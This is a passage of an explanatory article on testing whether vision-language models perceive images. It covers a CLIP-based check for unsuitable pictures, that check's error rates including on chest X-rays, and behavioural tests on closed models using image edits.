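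Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, instead check whether the picture suits the question. They use a separate CLIP model to measure how well the question matches the picture and its patches. Their score combines four measurements:

$$\text{score} = 0.50\,c + 0.25\,\ell + 0.15\,g + 0.10\,s.$$

Here $c$ is the match between the question and the whole picture at the end of the encoder, and $\ell$ is the average match of the ten best patches in the later half of the encoder's layers. The gain $g$ is $\ell$ minus the same average for the earlier half, and $s$ is the slope of the match from layer to layer. The idea is that evidence relevant to the question should stand out more clearly as the encoder processes the right picture.

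Miah and colleagues tested this on about 19,000 pairs of questions and pictures. A quarter had the right picture, and the rest had a blank picture or a wrong one from the same domain or another domain. The score alone correctly sorted 83.5% of the pairs into matching, unrelated and blank. A fuller version, which also uses the vision-language model's judgement of the picture, reached 84.5% to 88.4% across 14 models. It accepted wrong or blank pictures in 5.9% to 7.2% of all pairs, compared with 57.3% to 75.0% when the models answered without a check. It added about 6% to the running time.

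The mirage rate here is a share of all pairs, including those with the right picture. The share of unsuitable pictures that got through is therefore a third higher, at 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. The check also rejects right pictures. It sorted 11.8% of Opus's pairs wrongly, and unsuitable pictures that it let through made up 6.2 percentage points of that. Since it recognised blank pictures almost perfectly, most of the other 5.6 points must have been right pictures that it rejected. Right pictures made up only a quarter of the test, so it may have rejected up to 22% of them.

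Wrongly blocking valid pictures would be a serious problem in ordinary use, where nearly everyone uploads the right picture. Suppose 100 of 10,000 uploads are unsuitable, in the same mix as in the test. The check would catch about 92 of them and wrongly block up to 2,200 valid ones. An operator could loosen the threshold, but more unsuitable pictures would then get through.

Some of the most dangerous errors are also the hardest to catch. When Miah and colleagues paired questions about chest X-rays with X-rays from other patients, the score ranked the right picture above the wrong one 49.7% of the time, no better than a coin toss. The fuller version also did much worse on chest X-rays when it had not been trained on them, letting through unsuitable pictures in 24.4% of all pairs.

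Asking the model the same question several times is a poor test of whether it perceived the image, because a model with a strong prior will repeat the same unsupported answer. Miah and colleagues measured how much 11 sampled answers from one model varied, which separated suitable from unsuitable pictures in 60.6% of the paired comparisons. Rewording the question and checking for consistency reached only 55.0%. A probe on the model's activations reached 90.3%, but it requires access to the weights and separate training for each model.

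Even a perfect version of Miah and colleagues' check would show only that the picture was suitable, not that the model perceived it, since the model could still ignore the picture. They also note that the check does not establish whether an answer is correct. It is a good safeguard against failed uploads and mixed-up files, but testing for anything more requires changing the picture and seeing whether the model's answer changes.

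### What behaviour reveals about a closed model

Only the last test in the sequence requires access to the weights. Sun and colleagues ran all 15 of their models, including GPT-5 and Claude, through ordinary APIs. The functional definition of perception concerns how answers depend on images, which a tester can observe by changing the images. If GPT-6.2 Astra's answers follow single-digit edits to new photographs, stay the same after empty edits, and are consistent when questions are repeated, there is good evidence that it reads numbers from pictures, even if the tester knows nothing about its architecture.

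The number of trials limits how strong a conclusion this test supports. If the answers follow 50 out of 50 edits, we can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than about 6% of edits of that kind. Results from large printed numbers are weak evidence about small handwritten ones. Asadi and colleagues likewise warn that accurate, seemingly grounded descriptions in a general domain do not guarantee equally good ones for chest X-rays.

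A user who tests a closed system may be testing the service around the model as well as the model itself. The service may shrink images before the model receives them, run tools, add hidden instructions or switch to a new version. If a small detail makes no difference to the answer, the service may have removed it before the model received the image. A tester can reduce this problem by recording the version and settings, repeating the test after updates and including an enlarged copy of the detail.

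A model's behaviour is least informative when the image matches its prior, as with a red strawberry. To check one particular answer, a tester should therefore ask about a detail the model would get wrong if it relied on its prior. For example, the tester could add a small marker to an X-ray in a random position and ask where it is. If the model locates the marker, it used that part of the X-ray, though its diagnosis may still have come from somewhere else.
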